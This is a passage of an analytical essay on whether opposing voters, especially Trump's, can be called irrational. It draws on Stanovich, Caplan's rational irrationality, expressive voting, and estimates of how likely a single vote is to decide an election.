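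Researchers have also disputed whether the voters Frank described were typical. The political scientist Larry Bartels agreed that white voters without college degrees had become much less Democratic, but found in *What's the Matter with What's the Matter with Kansas?* (2006) that this had happened almost entirely in the South. In other versions of his critique, he defined the working class as the poorest third by income. Frank replied that this definition includes retired people and recent graduates and leaves out many union members. He cited a 2009 paper by the sociologist David Brady and two colleagues, who sorted voters by occupation and found that white working-class men had moved sharply towards the Republicans since 1992, in the South and elsewhere. Frank was right about the direction of the change, and in 2016 Trump beat Clinton by 39 points among white voters without degrees.

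Bartels also found that economic issues carried the most weight with white voters, whether or not they had degrees. Most of the white working-class voters in Frank's story placed themselves closer to the Democrats on social issues such as abortion, but closer to the Republicans on economic ones. Stanovich defends these voters by saying that they may be sacrificing money for their values. If Bartels is right, many of them may not have thought they were sacrificing anything, so this defence would not apply to them. Whether they were rational would then depend on their reasons for preferring Republican economic policy. Bartels's data are from before Trump's time, and voters who have joined the Republicans since may be different.

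Voters can also prefer Republican economic policy without expecting to gain from it personally. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel finds it puzzling that so many Americans on low and middle incomes support Trump, whose policies he thinks leave them worse off. In *Do Voters Pursue Their Economic Self-Interest?* (2025), he lists three explanations that economists usually give: the candidate misled the voters, opponents blocked what he had promised, or the voters misunderstood what the policies would do. He thinks the third applies to Trump's tariffs.

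Frankel adds a fourth explanation, that some people are not trying to vote for their economic interests. A voter might realise that Trump will cut her health benefits and accept this because she believes in small government. She can keep claiming the benefits without hypocrisy, since she wants everybody to give them up together. Frankel starts from the same puzzle as the critics but ends up close to Stanovich.

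Voters can also have material interests that a comparison of taxes and benefits leaves out. History News Network's *What's the Matter with Kansas?* gives the example of discrimination. If employers pass over better-qualified minority applicants, some white applicants get better jobs, even if society as a whole is worse off. A white voter who opposes enforcing discrimination laws may therefore be pursuing his own interests accurately, and the objection to his vote is moral.

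The fact that a policy has hurt a voter is weak evidence that it is irrational for them to vote for the party responsible. *Trumper admits he can't afford Trump's economy* (Rozsa, 2026) quotes Dan Lloyd, a 63-year-old carpenter in Arizona who was paying $4.39 a gallon for petrol. Lloyd blamed Trump for the price but still expected to vote Republican in the midterm elections, because he thought the Democratic Party had "lost its way". Another voter called the Republicans the "lesser of two evils". Rozsa also quotes a specialist on cults, who attributes such loyalty to demonising the other side. That may be true of some voters, but Lloyd's remarks don't require that explanation. He is choosing between two parties, and knowing that one has cost him money doesn't tell him that the other would have cost him less.

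### Choosing between Ted Cruz and Al Sharpton

Stanovich argues that no rule fixes how much weight voters should give a candidate's character. He asks Democrats to imagine a presidential election between Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican senator, and Al Sharpton, a civil rights activist and Democrat. In his example, Sharpton shares their worldview but is poorly suited to the presidency, while Cruz is better suited but has a worldview they dislike. Of the Democrats he can get to answer, a substantial number say they would vote for Sharpton, citing the Supreme Court, abortion and gun laws. Trump's voters gave the same kind of reasons when they cited the border and immigration law.

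Stanovich uses conversation to make the same kind of comparison that psychologists make with a matched-information design. A Democrat who would vote for Sharpton but calls Trump's voters irrational for overlooking Trump's character holds them to a standard she does not apply to herself.

This is a good test of consistency, but it doesn't show that either choice is rational, since both voters could be giving character too little weight. It also doesn't work against a Democrat who would vote for Cruz. Stanovich replies that even she would understand a fellow Democrat who chose Sharpton, and would never call him irrational. He is probably right, but experiments on myside bias show that partisans are lenient with their allies, so her leniency is poor evidence that the choice is rational. He also doesn't say how many Democrats he asked or how many chose Sharpton.

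Even without a precise rule for weighing a candidate's temperament against his policies, some weightings can be clearly unreasonable. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, but some men are clearly bald. Likewise, two sensible people who care about staying alive might disagree about whether a candidate's bad temper outweighs a good tax policy, and still agree that it would be foolish to elect a man who is likely to start a nuclear war out of pique. Stanovich has shown that a wide range of weightings is reasonable. To clear Trump's voters of irrationality, he would also need to show that theirs fell within that range.

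Character matters partly because it helps predict what a candidate will do, so the weight a voter gives it is not entirely a matter of taste. Even a voter who cares only about worldview needs the candidate to act on it, and a dishonest or erratic one may not. Suppose a voter values a border policy at 100 points and cares about nothing else. One candidate is almost certain to deliver half of the policy, which is worth 50 to her. Another promises all of it, but judging by his record there is only a 30% chance that he will deliver it, and otherwise he will do nothing. His expected value is 30, so she should vote for the first candidate. She is using character as evidence of what she will get, not trading worldview for it, and she can do that well or badly.

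### Voting to express a value

People may also vote to affirm their values or identity rather than to change the result, an aim that doesn't depend on who wins. This is called expressive voting, and the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky developed a theory of it in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). They start from the fact that a single vote hardly ever decides an election. A shopper who chooses an expensive coat has to pay for it, but someone who votes for a candidate whose policies would cost her money will almost certainly get the same government however she votes.

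Suppose that one candidate's victory would cost a voter $2,000, and that the satisfaction of voting for him is worth $1 to her. If her vote has a one in 100,000 chance of being decisive, its expected cost is two cents ($2,000 ÷ 100,000), so she gains 98 cents by voting for him. If a majority of voters are in the same position, he wins, and each of them loses $2,000 for $1 of satisfaction. None of them would have voted for him if she alone had decided the election. An electorate can therefore choose badly by its members' own standards even though each member votes rationally.

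Frankel argues for something similar from the fact that people vote at all. Since they know that one vote rarely matters, they must vote for other reasons, such as being good citizens, setting an example to their children or supporting their "team". He suggests that the same motives could explain which way they vote. This is plausible for the wish to support a team, but the wish to be a good citizen could just as easily lead someone to study the policies and vote for the best ones.

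Stanovich uses an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick to argue that expressive voting can be rational. Nozick held that an action can have symbolic utility, meaning that it has value because of what it stands for rather than what it causes. People who would never miss an election may know that their vote has too little effect to justify the effort, but voting represents the kind of person they are. Stanovich compares them to shoppers who gave up things they liked on principle when they boycotted non-union grapes in the 1970s or South African goods in the 1980s.

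Nozick did not approve of every symbolic act. He mentioned anti-drug programmes that continue after evidence shows they do not reduce drug use, because they have come to symbolise concern about the problem. He advised caution about giving up such actions, since nobody wants a life without symbolic meaning, but he also warned that conflicts can escalate into violence when they take on symbolic meaning. The greatest danger, he wrote in 1993, is that people will do something with terrible consequences because its "positive symbolic meaning is so great".

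Stanovich quotes this warning and calls it chilling in light of the attacks of 11 September 2001. He nonetheless claims that in elections there is no rational way to weigh the worth of a signal against its bad consequences. He adds that it is itself irrational to think one can judge someone else's expressive act. In his examples, Republicans see the folly when Democratic city councils sell their shares in companies the left dislikes and earn less on the city's money, while Democrats see it when Republicans support "just say no" campaigns without caring whether they work.

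These examples show that partisans judge each other's gestures harshly and their own kindly, but the effects of a gesture can still be checked. An accountant can work out what selling the shares cost the city, and a researcher can find out whether a campaign reduced drug use. Whether the gesture was worth what it sacrificed is a further question, but it sometimes has an answer too if Nozick was right that some gestures sacrifice too much.

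Nozick's warning is harder to apply to a single voter, because her ballot alone has almost no bad consequences for the symbolism to outweigh. It applies better to politicians and activists, whose gestures can start conflicts. A voter could apply it to herself by asking whether she would still send the message if hers were the only vote. If she would not, she is relying on other people to prevent what she is voting for.

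An expressive vote can also fail to convey what the voter meant. A candidate stands for positions on many issues, as Frankel points out, so a voter cannot show what she thinks about each of them by choosing one person. Someone who votes for an extreme candidate to protest against hospital closures may see the result reported as a turn against immigration. If her aim was to be understood, her vote was a bad way to achieve it.

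### When a vote defeats the voter's own aim

If any goal is allowed, it may seem that no vote could be irrational, because a sympathetic observer can always think of a goal that it served. The woman who voted by ballot order, for example, would have voted sensibly if she had wanted to reward people with names early in the alphabet. In *Stop trying to rationalize voters and their decisions*, the political economist Tibor Rutar (2026) complains that when people choose someone like Trump, observers' first instinct is too often to rationalise the choice.

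Some economists treat choices as "revealed preferences", identifying what people want with whatever they choose. On that view, a vote can hardly conflict with the voter's own aims. The philosopher Brian Leiter rejects this as an account of people's interests, because ignorance and irrationality affect what people desire, and they may later recognise that getting it was bad for them. In *How Are Ideologies False?*, Leiter (2024) distinguishes intrinsic interests, which are good for a person as ends or essential to survival, from extrinsic interests, which are the means of getting them. He discusses Karl Marx's example of the peasants and workers who fought in the French Revolution. They were right that the monarchy was bad for them, but on Marx's account they were wrong to think that the political liberties the middle class wanted would free them.

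An imaginary case shows how a vote can go wrong in this way. Ray works at a plant that builds farm trailers from imported steel, and his only aim in this election is to keep the plant open. One candidate, Hall, promises a 25% tariff on imported steel. Her opponent, Moss, would keep trade policy as it is. Ray reasons that taxes on foreign goods help American factories, so he votes for Hall.

Each trailer contains $8,000 of steel and earns the plant a profit of $1,500. The tariff would add $2,000 to the plant's costs, so it would lose $500 on each one. It could not easily raise its prices, because the tariff doesn't apply to finished trailers from abroad. Since the plant is all that Ray cares about here, he should vote for whichever candidate gives it the better chance.

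| | Chance that the plant stays open if Hall wins | Chance that it stays open if Moss wins |
|---|---|---|
| What Ray believes | 90% | 60% |
| What the evidence supports | 30% | 80% |

Ray's vote works against his own aim. It will almost certainly change nothing, but if it were decisive, it would make the plant more likely to close. Whether he was irrational depends on what happened before he voted:

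- If nobody had told him what the steel cost or that the tariff left out finished trailers, he made a reasonable mistake.
- If his manager, whom he trusts about everything else at work, showed him the figures and he dismissed them because he supports Hall's party, he was epistemically irrational. Given his beliefs, voting for Hall still made sense.
- If he accepted the figures and voted for Hall out of habit, he was instrumentally irrational, and his beliefs were not at fault.

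Ray's vote would be reasonable if he wanted to stand by American steelworkers, but in this case the plant is his only aim. With real voters, an observer needs evidence of their aims apart from the vote. She could ask them before the election what they want, or see whether they regret their choice once they learn its effects. If she credits them with a new aim whenever the old one fails to explain their votes, calling those votes rational tells us nothing about them.

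In The Skeptic Zone's *Irrational Trump Voters* (2017), a liberal blogger makes the same complaint about Trump's voters that one could make about Ray. The blogger accepts much of Stanovich's essay, including the point that people may vote for their values, but argues that many of these voters also wanted jobs and economic relief, and instead got tax bills geared towards the wealthy and plans to replace Obamacare with less coverage at higher cost. They also had reason to doubt Trump's promises when they voted, because fact-checkers had found him the least truthful of the candidates.

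This is the best reply to Stanovich's argument about aims, because it takes voters' goals as given and concerns whether they had good grounds for expecting Trump to serve them. The blogger's evidence about what Trump did in office is irrelevant, since voters could not have had it in November 2016. The evidence about his honesty is relevant but not sufficient. A voter who wanted a new trade policy and thought there was only a 20% chance that Trump would deliver it could still reasonably prefer him to an opponent who had not promised it. To show that the vote was irrational, the blogger would need to show that these voters should have expected Clinton to serve their aims better. Frankel comes closer with the narrower complaint that anyone should have been able to tell that Trump could not bring down prices or end the war in Ukraine on his first day in office. But a voter who took those promises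 as exaggeration was not deceived by them.

Some Marxists use the term "false consciousness" for beliefs that lead people to accept arrangements that harm them. Kogelmann (2024), in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, notes that the social theorist Steven Lukes has applied the term to poor people who vote Republican. Following the philosopher Jon Elster, Kogelmann asks why people would accept such beliefs when others that suit them better are available. The usual answer is that the ruling class controls schools, churches and the news. Kogelmann thinks this is incomplete because people must also have some wish to believe what they hear. He suggests that believing the system is fair lets them think well of themselves and encourages them to make the most of their position. If he is right, a belief that works against one of a person's aims may serve another, so pointing out the harm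 is not enough to show that the person is worse off overall.

Voters can also fail by their own standards because their preferences conflict. If a voter prefers Adams to Brown, Brown to Clark and Clark to Adams, then whichever candidate she picks, she would rather have another.

A more common conflict concerns character. Suppose Ruth, a Republican, refuses to vote for a Democrat because he lied about his debts, saying that no policy could make up for it. Four years later she votes for a Republican who told the same lie, saying that policy matters more. Stanovich claims that no rule fixes how much weight character should get, but Ruth chose a weight herself and then did not keep to it. She may have changed her mind, or the second election may have been more important. But if she would still reject a Democrat for the same lie, whatever his policies, her standard depends on the candidate's party.

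### Whether the aims themselves can be irrational

Everything so far has taken voters' aims as given. Stanovich's argument assumes a view associated with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that people could use reason to work out what is true and how to get what they want, but not what to want. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He meant that a desire, unlike a belief, does not describe anything and so cannot be false. He did not mean that the preference was a good one.

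The philosopher Derek Parfit disagreed with Hume. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pain like everyone else, but is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much, and he isn't confused about the calendar. Parfit thought this pattern of concern was irrational in itself because it depends on an arbitrary line. A follower of Hume can reply that the man will want the pain to stop when Tuesday comes, so his aims conflict over time. But that reply works only if the man has a reason now to care about what he will want then, and on Hume's view he has that reason only if he happens to care.

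Parfit's example is convincing, but it does little to support calling opposing voters irrational. A voter who cared about flood victims only in counties whose names begin with M would have an aim like the one Parfit described. But many philosophers have defended caring more about fellow citizens than about foreigners, though others have attacked it. If it is a mistake, it is a moral one, and Hume's followers can agree, because they can call someone cruel or selfish without calling him irrational.

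Leiter describes objectivist views, which go further than Parfit's example by holding that some things are in a person's interest whether or not he wants them. On such a view, a voter could know all the facts, have consistent desires and still be mistaken about what is good for him. But supporters of these views usually justify their lists of good things by intuition, so a partisan will find it hard to prove claims about what is good for an opponent.

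The philosopher Robert Hanna rejects the purely instrumental view of rationality. In Against Professional Philosophy's *Misology Versus Irrationality* (2024), he treats voting for Trump again in 2024 as a case of misology, the hatred of reasoning. He thinks its main cause is that people believe self-interest is the highest good and reason is only a tool for pursuing it, so they reject principles of morality and logic that get in their way. On Stanovich's definition, people who successfully pursued their self-interest this way would be rational. Hanna and Stanovich could therefore agree on every fact about these voters and still disagree about whether to call them irrational.

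In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), Stanovich argued that people can and should criticise their own goals in the light of higher-order goals, which are goals about what to want. A voter who enjoys seeing the other party humiliated may wish that she didn't, and so have a reason to stop voting for that pleasure. Hume's followers can accept this, because the standard is still her own. An opponent with different higher-order goals cannot use it to condemn her.

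In the Quillette essay he gives a practical reason for a narrow definition of rationality. Broader definitions include judgements about which goals and worldviews are rational to have, and this makes it impossible to test the claim that somebody is irrational. That is a good reason for a psychologist to leave such judgements out of a test, but it doesn't show that they are all false. People can still debate goals as philosophers do, with arguments and examples.

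Stanovich seems to allow that some worldviews are worse than others. He says it is irrational for people to think they can discern that their own worldview is inherently superior, but adds in brackets that this applies "within the restricted set of viable Western political philosophies". He needs a limit like this, because otherwise he would have to call it irrational to think liberal democracy superior to Nazism. But he doesn't explain what makes a philosophy viable. If a viable philosophy is one with many supporters, Nazism was viable in Germany in 1932. If it is one that is morally acceptable, people can sometimes judge worldviews after all. The word "Western" may only reflect the subject of the essay, since living in the West does not make a political philosophy harder to assess.

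The best justification for the limit is that worldviews may be easy to compare at the extremes and hard to compare in the middle. A person can know that Nazism is worse than social democracy without being able to rank social democracy against moderate conservatism. This justification requires an argument that both worldviews of 2016 belong in the middle, but Stanovich only assumes that they do. Critics who think that Trump threatened democratic institutions would deny it.

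Worldviews also contain factual claims, which people can test even if they cannot rank the values. Coyne makes this point about Stanovich's argument in Why Evolution Is True. Someone who wants to restrict immigration because of its social effects may be wrong about those effects. Suppose a voter with the Country and Citizen outlook believes that closing the border would raise wages for American builders. On Stanovich's argument, others cannot call her irrational for putting American builders first, but economists can study whether those wages would rise, and her answer to that question can be good or bad.

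## Why one voter has little reason to think carefully

Ray could have spotted his mistake about the trailer plant by spending an evening reading its accounts before the election. But if he cares only about keeping his job, that evening would have been wasted. The American economist Anthony Downs explained why in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Later economists have used his argument both to excuse voters for knowing little and to accuse them of thinking badly.

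### What an evening of study is worth

Studying can help Ray only by changing how he votes, and that helps him only if his vote is decisive, meaning that it changes who wins. The value of the study therefore depends on the chance that his vote is decisive (p), how much he would gain if the better candidate for him won (B), and how much the study raises his chance of choosing that candidate (d). If it costs him c in time and effort, his net benefit is

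p × B × d − c.

Suppose that losing his job would cost Ray $20,000, and that the plant is 50 percentage points more likely to stay open if Moss wins. A Moss victory is then worth $10,000 to him. Suppose also that the accounts are so clear that reading them is certain to move him from Hall to Moss, which means d equals 1. If Ray alone chose the winner, he should be willing to pay up to $10,000 for the evening spent reading them. If his vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive, the evening is worth less than two hundredths of a cent. Most study is less conclusive, and if it raised his chance of choosing correctly by only five percentage points, the evening would be worth a twentieth as much.

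Economists call Ray's position rational ignorance, which means staying uninformed because the expected benefit to oneself is too small to justify the effort of learning. Stephen Bennett and Jeffrey Friedman have argued that the idea contradicts itself, because nobody can know what a piece of information is worth before having it. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *Reply to My Critics*, answered that people only need a rough idea of what they are missing. He gave the example of spam emails, which almost everyone deletes unread, rightly in his view, even though one of the offers might be genuine. He added that the theory explains why Americans now know more about driving cars than riding horses, which would be hard to understand if all ignorance were accidental.

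Some people follow politics because they enjoy it, so learning about it is no burden to them. Downs's argument does not imply that they will be ignorant, but it gives them no reason to prefer a dull report that would correct their opinions to an entertaining one that confirms them.

### How often one vote decides

*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there, so a vote is decisive only if the state would otherwise be tied and its electoral votes settle the national result. A week before the election, Gelman and colleagues used forecasts for each state to estimate both chances and multiplied them. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado,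 a voter's chance of being decisive was about 1 in 10 million.

The forecaster pakremp repeated the calculation for 2016 and found that a vote's chance of being decisive varied enormously between states. New Hampshire had a 4% chance of being critical to the national result and, if it was, a 1 in 40,000 chance of a tie, so a vote there had about a 1 in 1 million chance of being decisive. California was much more likely to be critical (61%) because it has so many electoral votes, but it leaned so heavily towards Clinton that a tie was almost impossible. A vote there had a 1 in 7 billion chance of being decisive, and a vote in Oklahoma had a 1 in 30 billion chance.

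*The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024) uses Silver's forecasting model to estimate the effect of one vote. In that model, an extra percentage point in Pennsylvania, or about 68,000 votes, would have raised Kamala Harris's chance of winning the presidency by two points. Each extra vote would therefore have raised it by 1 in 3.4 million. For the average vote nationally, the figure was about an eighth as large, or 1 in 28 million. By the week before the election, with the race still close, Neyman's estimate for Pennsylvania had risen to about 1 in 1 million.

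Neyman, who wanted Harris to win, argued that fellow supporters had put the chance of one vote mattering far too high. Fewer than 100,000 votes in the right states had decided three of the previous six elections, and some people concluded that each vote in a swing state had a 1 in 100,000 chance of mattering. But nobody knows beforehand which states those will be. Someone relying on a respected forecast in August 2016 might have knocked on doors in New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election.

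Other people make the opposite mistake and put the chance of a tie at something like 1 in 10⁹⁰. One way to get such a number is to assume that each of a million voters independently has exactly a 51% chance of choosing the favourite. The favourite's share would then be so close to 51% that a tie would be all but impossible. But no forecaster knows this probability exactly. It might be 49% or 53%, and once the calculation allows for that, a tie becomes much more likely.

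The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out a minimum chance of an exact tie in elections that a simple majority decides, assuming that the forecast of a candidate's vote share has a single peak. If the peak is on the favourite's side of 50%, the chance of a tie is at least twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters. This is because the forecast curve slopes downwards from 50% to the underdog's best possible result, so its height at 50% is at least its average height over that half of the range. In a mayoral election with 100,000 voters and an underdog who has a 20% chance, the chance of a tie is at least 0.4 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 250,000. The rule does not work for a single state in a presidential election, as the figure for California shows.

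80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* argues that a single vote has the same expected effect when courts and recounts settle close elections as it would if it mattered only in an exact tie, because each extra vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of avoiding a dispute or of winning one. This answers the objection that a single vote can never decide an election because courts and recounts settle the close ones.

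A single vote is more likely to decide a smaller election. *What makes voters turn out* cites a 2003 estimate by Mulligan and Hunter that about one in 100,000 votes in US congressional elections, and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. But voters usually gain less from choosing well in smaller elections. If having the better state legislator is worth $300 a year to a voter, a 1 in 15,000 chance of deciding the election is worth two cents a year.

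### Voters who care about other people

All these sums assume that the voter counts only her own gains. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan dropped this assumption in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). Suppose a voter thinks one candidate would make the average American $100 better off, and she values a dollar for a stranger as much as a dollar for herself. The right result is worth $100 × 330 million to her, or $33 billion. Multiplying that by her 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election gives $550. If studying the candidates raises her chance of choosing the right one by five points, it is worth about $27 to her, which might justify an hour or two.

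The reply works because the number of people cancels out. In a country with twice as many people, each vote is about half as likely to be decisive, but the result affects twice as many people. A selfish voter's stake does not grow with the population.

The table applies the same assumptions to the estimates above, using a population of 330 million throughout.

| Voter | Chance of being decisive | Expected value of a $10,000 private stake | Expected value of $100 for every American | Value of study that improves her choice by five points, if she counts every American |
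|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 2008 | 1 in 60 million | 0.02 cents | $550 | $27 |
| Average, 2024 | 1 in 28 million | 0.04 cents | $1,180 | $59 |
| Pennsylvania, 2024 | 1 in 3.4 million | 0.3 cents | $9,700 | $485 |
| New Hampshire, 2016 | 1 in 1 million | 1 cent | $33,000 | $1,650 |
| Oklahoma, 2016 | 1 in 30 billion | 0.00003 cents | $1.10 | 6 cents |

An unselfish voter therefore had good reason to study the 2016 presidential election if they lived in New Hampshire, but almost none if they lived in Oklahoma. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman (2024) says he thinks voting can be rational for people who care about others when the stakes are high and the election looks close, but not for everyone.

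Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, states a similar conclusion as a general rule, that voting to change the result is rational if electing the better candidate would benefit the average citizen by at least twice what voting costs the voter, and if the chance of being decisive is high enough. Lecture notes from Pomona College (2022) give the threshold for that chance as one divided by the number of citizens. By pakremp's estimates, the chance fell below 1 in 330 million in 27 of the 50 states in 2016, including California, Texas and New York. The notes also raise a worry about the method. If a big enough stake can outweigh any tiny chance, almost any remote possibility could determine what we do, and it is not obvious that it should.

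The reply also assumes that voters care a great deal about strangers. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at one cent would find the studying worth 27 cents instead of $27. The reply further assumes that studying improves the voter's choice. If Maria reads six studies on policing and takes in only the three she likes, she may become more confident without becoming more likely to be right. The d in Downs's formula would then be zero, and no amount of concern for other people would make the reading worthwhile.

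A close election raises a further doubt about d, because roughly half of the other voters disagree with her. If they are as well informed and honest as she is, she has no obvious reason to think her side is right, and a vote that is as likely to be wrong as right has no expected value. 80,000 Hours replies that most voters know little and many are not trying to work out what is best for everyone, so someone who looks up basic facts and expert opinion will have an advantage. This is reasonable, but nearly every partisan would say that she had done this and her opponents had not, and the 2016 surveys of Trump's and Clinton's supporters show that such confidence is weak evidence of being right.

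Even an unselfish voter has other ways to help people. According to 80,000 Hours, learning enough to vote well could take a person who ignores politics a week's work, and spending that week on an important job or donating the earnings would often do more good. It suggests asking a bright friend who shares one's values and follows politics how to vote. This is sensible if the friend is reliable, but people tend to share their friends' politics, so relying on friends can also spread a group's mistakes.

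### From ignorance to bias

Rational ignorance may do a democracy little harm. Suppose 10% of voters know which candidate has the better economic policy, and the other 90% know nothing and vote at random. The random votes split 45 to 45, so the better candidate wins with 55%. Many economists have argued in this way that the public's errors cancel out.

Caplan disagrees, arguing in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay published ahead of his book of the same name, that voters tend to make the same mistakes. If the uninformed 90% lean 60 to 40 towards the worse candidate, that candidate wins with 54% of the whole vote even if every informed voter chooses the other one.

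He also thinks that ignorance cannot explain how voters behave. Someone who knows she knows nothing about immigration should have no firm opinion about it. Yet people who have barely looked into a subject are often sure of their conclusions and become angry when anyone contradicts them. Caplan explains this by what he calls rational irrationality, which means holding biased beliefs because they are pleasant and cost the believer almost nothing. His reasoning goes as follows:

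1. Some beliefs feel better than others. For example, it is more pleasant to blame foreigners for economic problems than to blame ourselves.
2. People are therefore tempted to relax their intellectual standards and shield the beliefs they like from criticism.
3. How far they give in depends on what the mistake would cost them.
4. A mistaken political belief costs the believer almost nothing, because one vote is so unlikely to change the result.
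5. People will therefore be more irrational about politics than about matters where they pay for their own mistakes.

Suppose Len owns a furniture shop and likes to believe that foreign goods are shoddy, because it flatters his town. He sells 500 chairs a year, and an equally good imported chair would cost him $40 less than the one he stocks. Ordering according to his belief costs him $20,000 a year, so he has a strong reason to examine some imported chairs. Then a candidate proposes a tariff on foreign goods that would cost Len's household $600 a year. If his vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, the expected cost to him of being wrong about the tariff is a thousandth of a cent a year. He can stock foreign chairs while still believing that foreign goods in general are shoddy, and vote accordingly.

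Pomona College's *Rational Irrationality* (2024), a set of notes on Caplan's book, contrasts his theory with Brennan and Lomasky's. In their theory, an expressive voter in Len's place could vote for the tariff while knowing it would make him poorer, whereas Caplan thinks voters sincerely believe in the policies they support.

The difference matters when we judge opposing voters. Downs's voter may be rational in both senses. He saves himself pointless effort and, if he is honest about how little he knows, his beliefs fit his evidence. Caplan's voter serves his own goals at the expense of epistemic rationality. A critic could fairly tell him he should have known better, though the voter would have no selfish reason to care. Whether anyone can really hold beliefs in this way is a separate dispute.

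Caplan's theory also applies to people who criticise other voters. A partisan enjoys believing that opposing voters are irrational, and being wrong about this harms her even less than being wrong about a tariff, because the belief does not by itself affect any policy.

Caplan says that voters support whatever they think is best for society, and that their material interests are a poor guide to how they vote. This fits awkwardly with the arithmetic of the unselfish voter. If people valued every stranger's dollar as their own, a mistaken political belief would cost them hundreds of expected dollars in an ordinary state. Caplan therefore needs voters who care enough about others to let that concern decide which policy they support, when support requires no sacrifice, but not enough to check whether the policy works. That seems a plausible description of most people, who readily wish strangers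 well but seldom give up an evening for them.

### Comparing the public with economists

To show that voters make the same mistakes, Caplan needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. For simple questions, he compares answers with official figures. In one survey he cites, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two biggest areas of federal spending, but only 14% named Social Security, the public pension programme. Foreign aid is about 1% of the budget and Social Security about 17%, according to figures that 80,000 Hours quotes.

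Official figures cannot settle harder questions, so for these he compares the public with people who are unusually likely to know the answer. He uses the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, in which economists and members of the public answered the same questions. Asked why the economy was not doing better, 47% of non-economists said that "too many immigrants" was a major reason, while 80% of economists said that it was not a reason at all. Non-economists also trusted markets less, especially international trade and the labour market, and were more pessimistic about the economy's past, present and future.

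The gap between economists' views and the public's shrank only slightly when Caplan adjusted for income, income growth, job security, sex and race, so economists' high pay and secure jobs explain little of it. Right-wing politics doesn't explain it either, because the typical economist in the survey was a moderate Democrat, and adjusting for party and ideology made the gap a little larger.

Bennett and Friedman replied that Caplan had ruled out two weak objections and ignored the real problem, "which is that economists are human beings." In his 2008 article, Caplan accepts this as a reason to be less confident, but not to dismiss expert opinion. He asks what would be evidence of public error if a very large disagreement between experts and everyone else is not.

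Caplan is right that the disagreement is evidence, but his adjustments can only remove biases that the survey measured. Students who like markets may be more likely to become economists, and years of training among people who agree with each other could strengthen the preference. A person's income and party would not reveal either effect. Caplan also shares the views he uses as the standard, and he recommends that governments rely less on voting and more on free markets. Economists could still be right about immigration, but for these reasons the survey is more convincing where economists have data than where a question mixes facts with values, as any question about whether the economy is doing well probably does.

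The survey also gives little evidence of why the public is mistaken. A newspaper that covers every factory closure but never reports that imported clothes have become cheaper could give its readers a false view of trade that none of them enjoys holding. They would share the mistake because they had read the same news. The public's pessimism is even harder for Caplan to explain, since it is not obvious why people would enjoy thinking that the economy is in decline. Perhaps they enjoy feeling that nobody can fool them, or having somebody to blame. But anyone who claims this needs evidence of the enjoyment other than the belief itself, just as an observer who attributes an aim to voters needs evidence of it other than their votes.

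Bennett and Friedman also object that if people are dogmatic because their votes do not matter, the most ignorant voters should be the most dogmatic. In fact, the most ignorant voters are the least ideological, and the dogmatic ones are usually well informed. Caplan accepts that extreme fanatics tend to be educated. He compares them to fundamentalist theologians, who know more about religion than most believers, although education generally makes people's religious views less literal. He admits that his theory does not specifically predict this pattern, but says it does not rule it out.

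In both comparisons, Caplan measures the public as a whole against some outside standard, so they don't support the claim that one party's voters are the irrational ones. He says the gap between economists and the public is much larger than the gap between the far left and the far right. If his theory is correct, it applies to voters on both sides.

### What voters think their votes can do

Downs and Caplan both assume that voters behave as if they knew how little one vote counts. An obvious objection is that millions of people vote, which looks odd if they think their vote makes no difference. Many supporters of minor parties vote for a major party instead to avoid "wasting" their vote, which seems to make sense only if they think it might affect the result. People who think their votes count would have a reason to choose carefully.

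Surveys suggest that many people greatly overestimate their influence. YouGov's *Does your vote count* reports a survey that asked Americans how likely their vote was to decide the 2012 presidential election. The median answer was 1 in 1,000, about 10,000 times too high even for a voter in a swing state.

But this does not explain why people vote. More than 40% of regular voters put their chance of deciding an election below 1 in a million, and people who thought their vote less likely to matter were more likely to vote. The researchers also asked voters in two Boston suburbs why they had come to vote. Two-thirds first gave a reason other than the result, such as civic duty or the right to complain. Most had apparently never thought about their chance of deciding the election until asked.

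Blais and Rheault (2011), in *Optimists and skeptics*, surveyed 3,707 people in British Columbia and Quebec in the last week of the 2008 Canadian federal election. Asked about their local constituency, 44.5% chose the statement that their vote "COULD decide who wins", 44.5% chose the statement that it would not, and 11% had no idea. A single vote could in theory decide any election, so those who chose the first statement were not necessarily wrong, but their answer does not show how likely they thought this was.

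The answers depended more on people's general outlook than on the facts. Blais and Rheault estimated that people who felt government ignored them had a 21% chance of choosing the optimistic statement, compared with 66% for people who felt it listened. The closeness of the local race made no difference to the answers of people who paid no attention to the news. Among the most attentive, the chance of choosing the optimistic statement rose from 6% in the safest constituencies to 58% in the closest. So attentive voters notice when their votes count for more, even if they do not know how much more.

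Overestimating one's influence weakens Downs's argument less than one might expect. A voter who has $10,000 at stake and thinks she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive should value her vote at $10. Study that makes her five percentage points more likely to choose the better candidate is then worth 50 cents to her, too little to justify an evening of reading. But if she were unselfish and counted a $100 benefit for each of 330 million people, she should value the same study at $1.65 million and give up her job to do it. Hardly anybody behaves like this, so either people value benefits to strangers at far less than $100 each, or they don't make this calculation.

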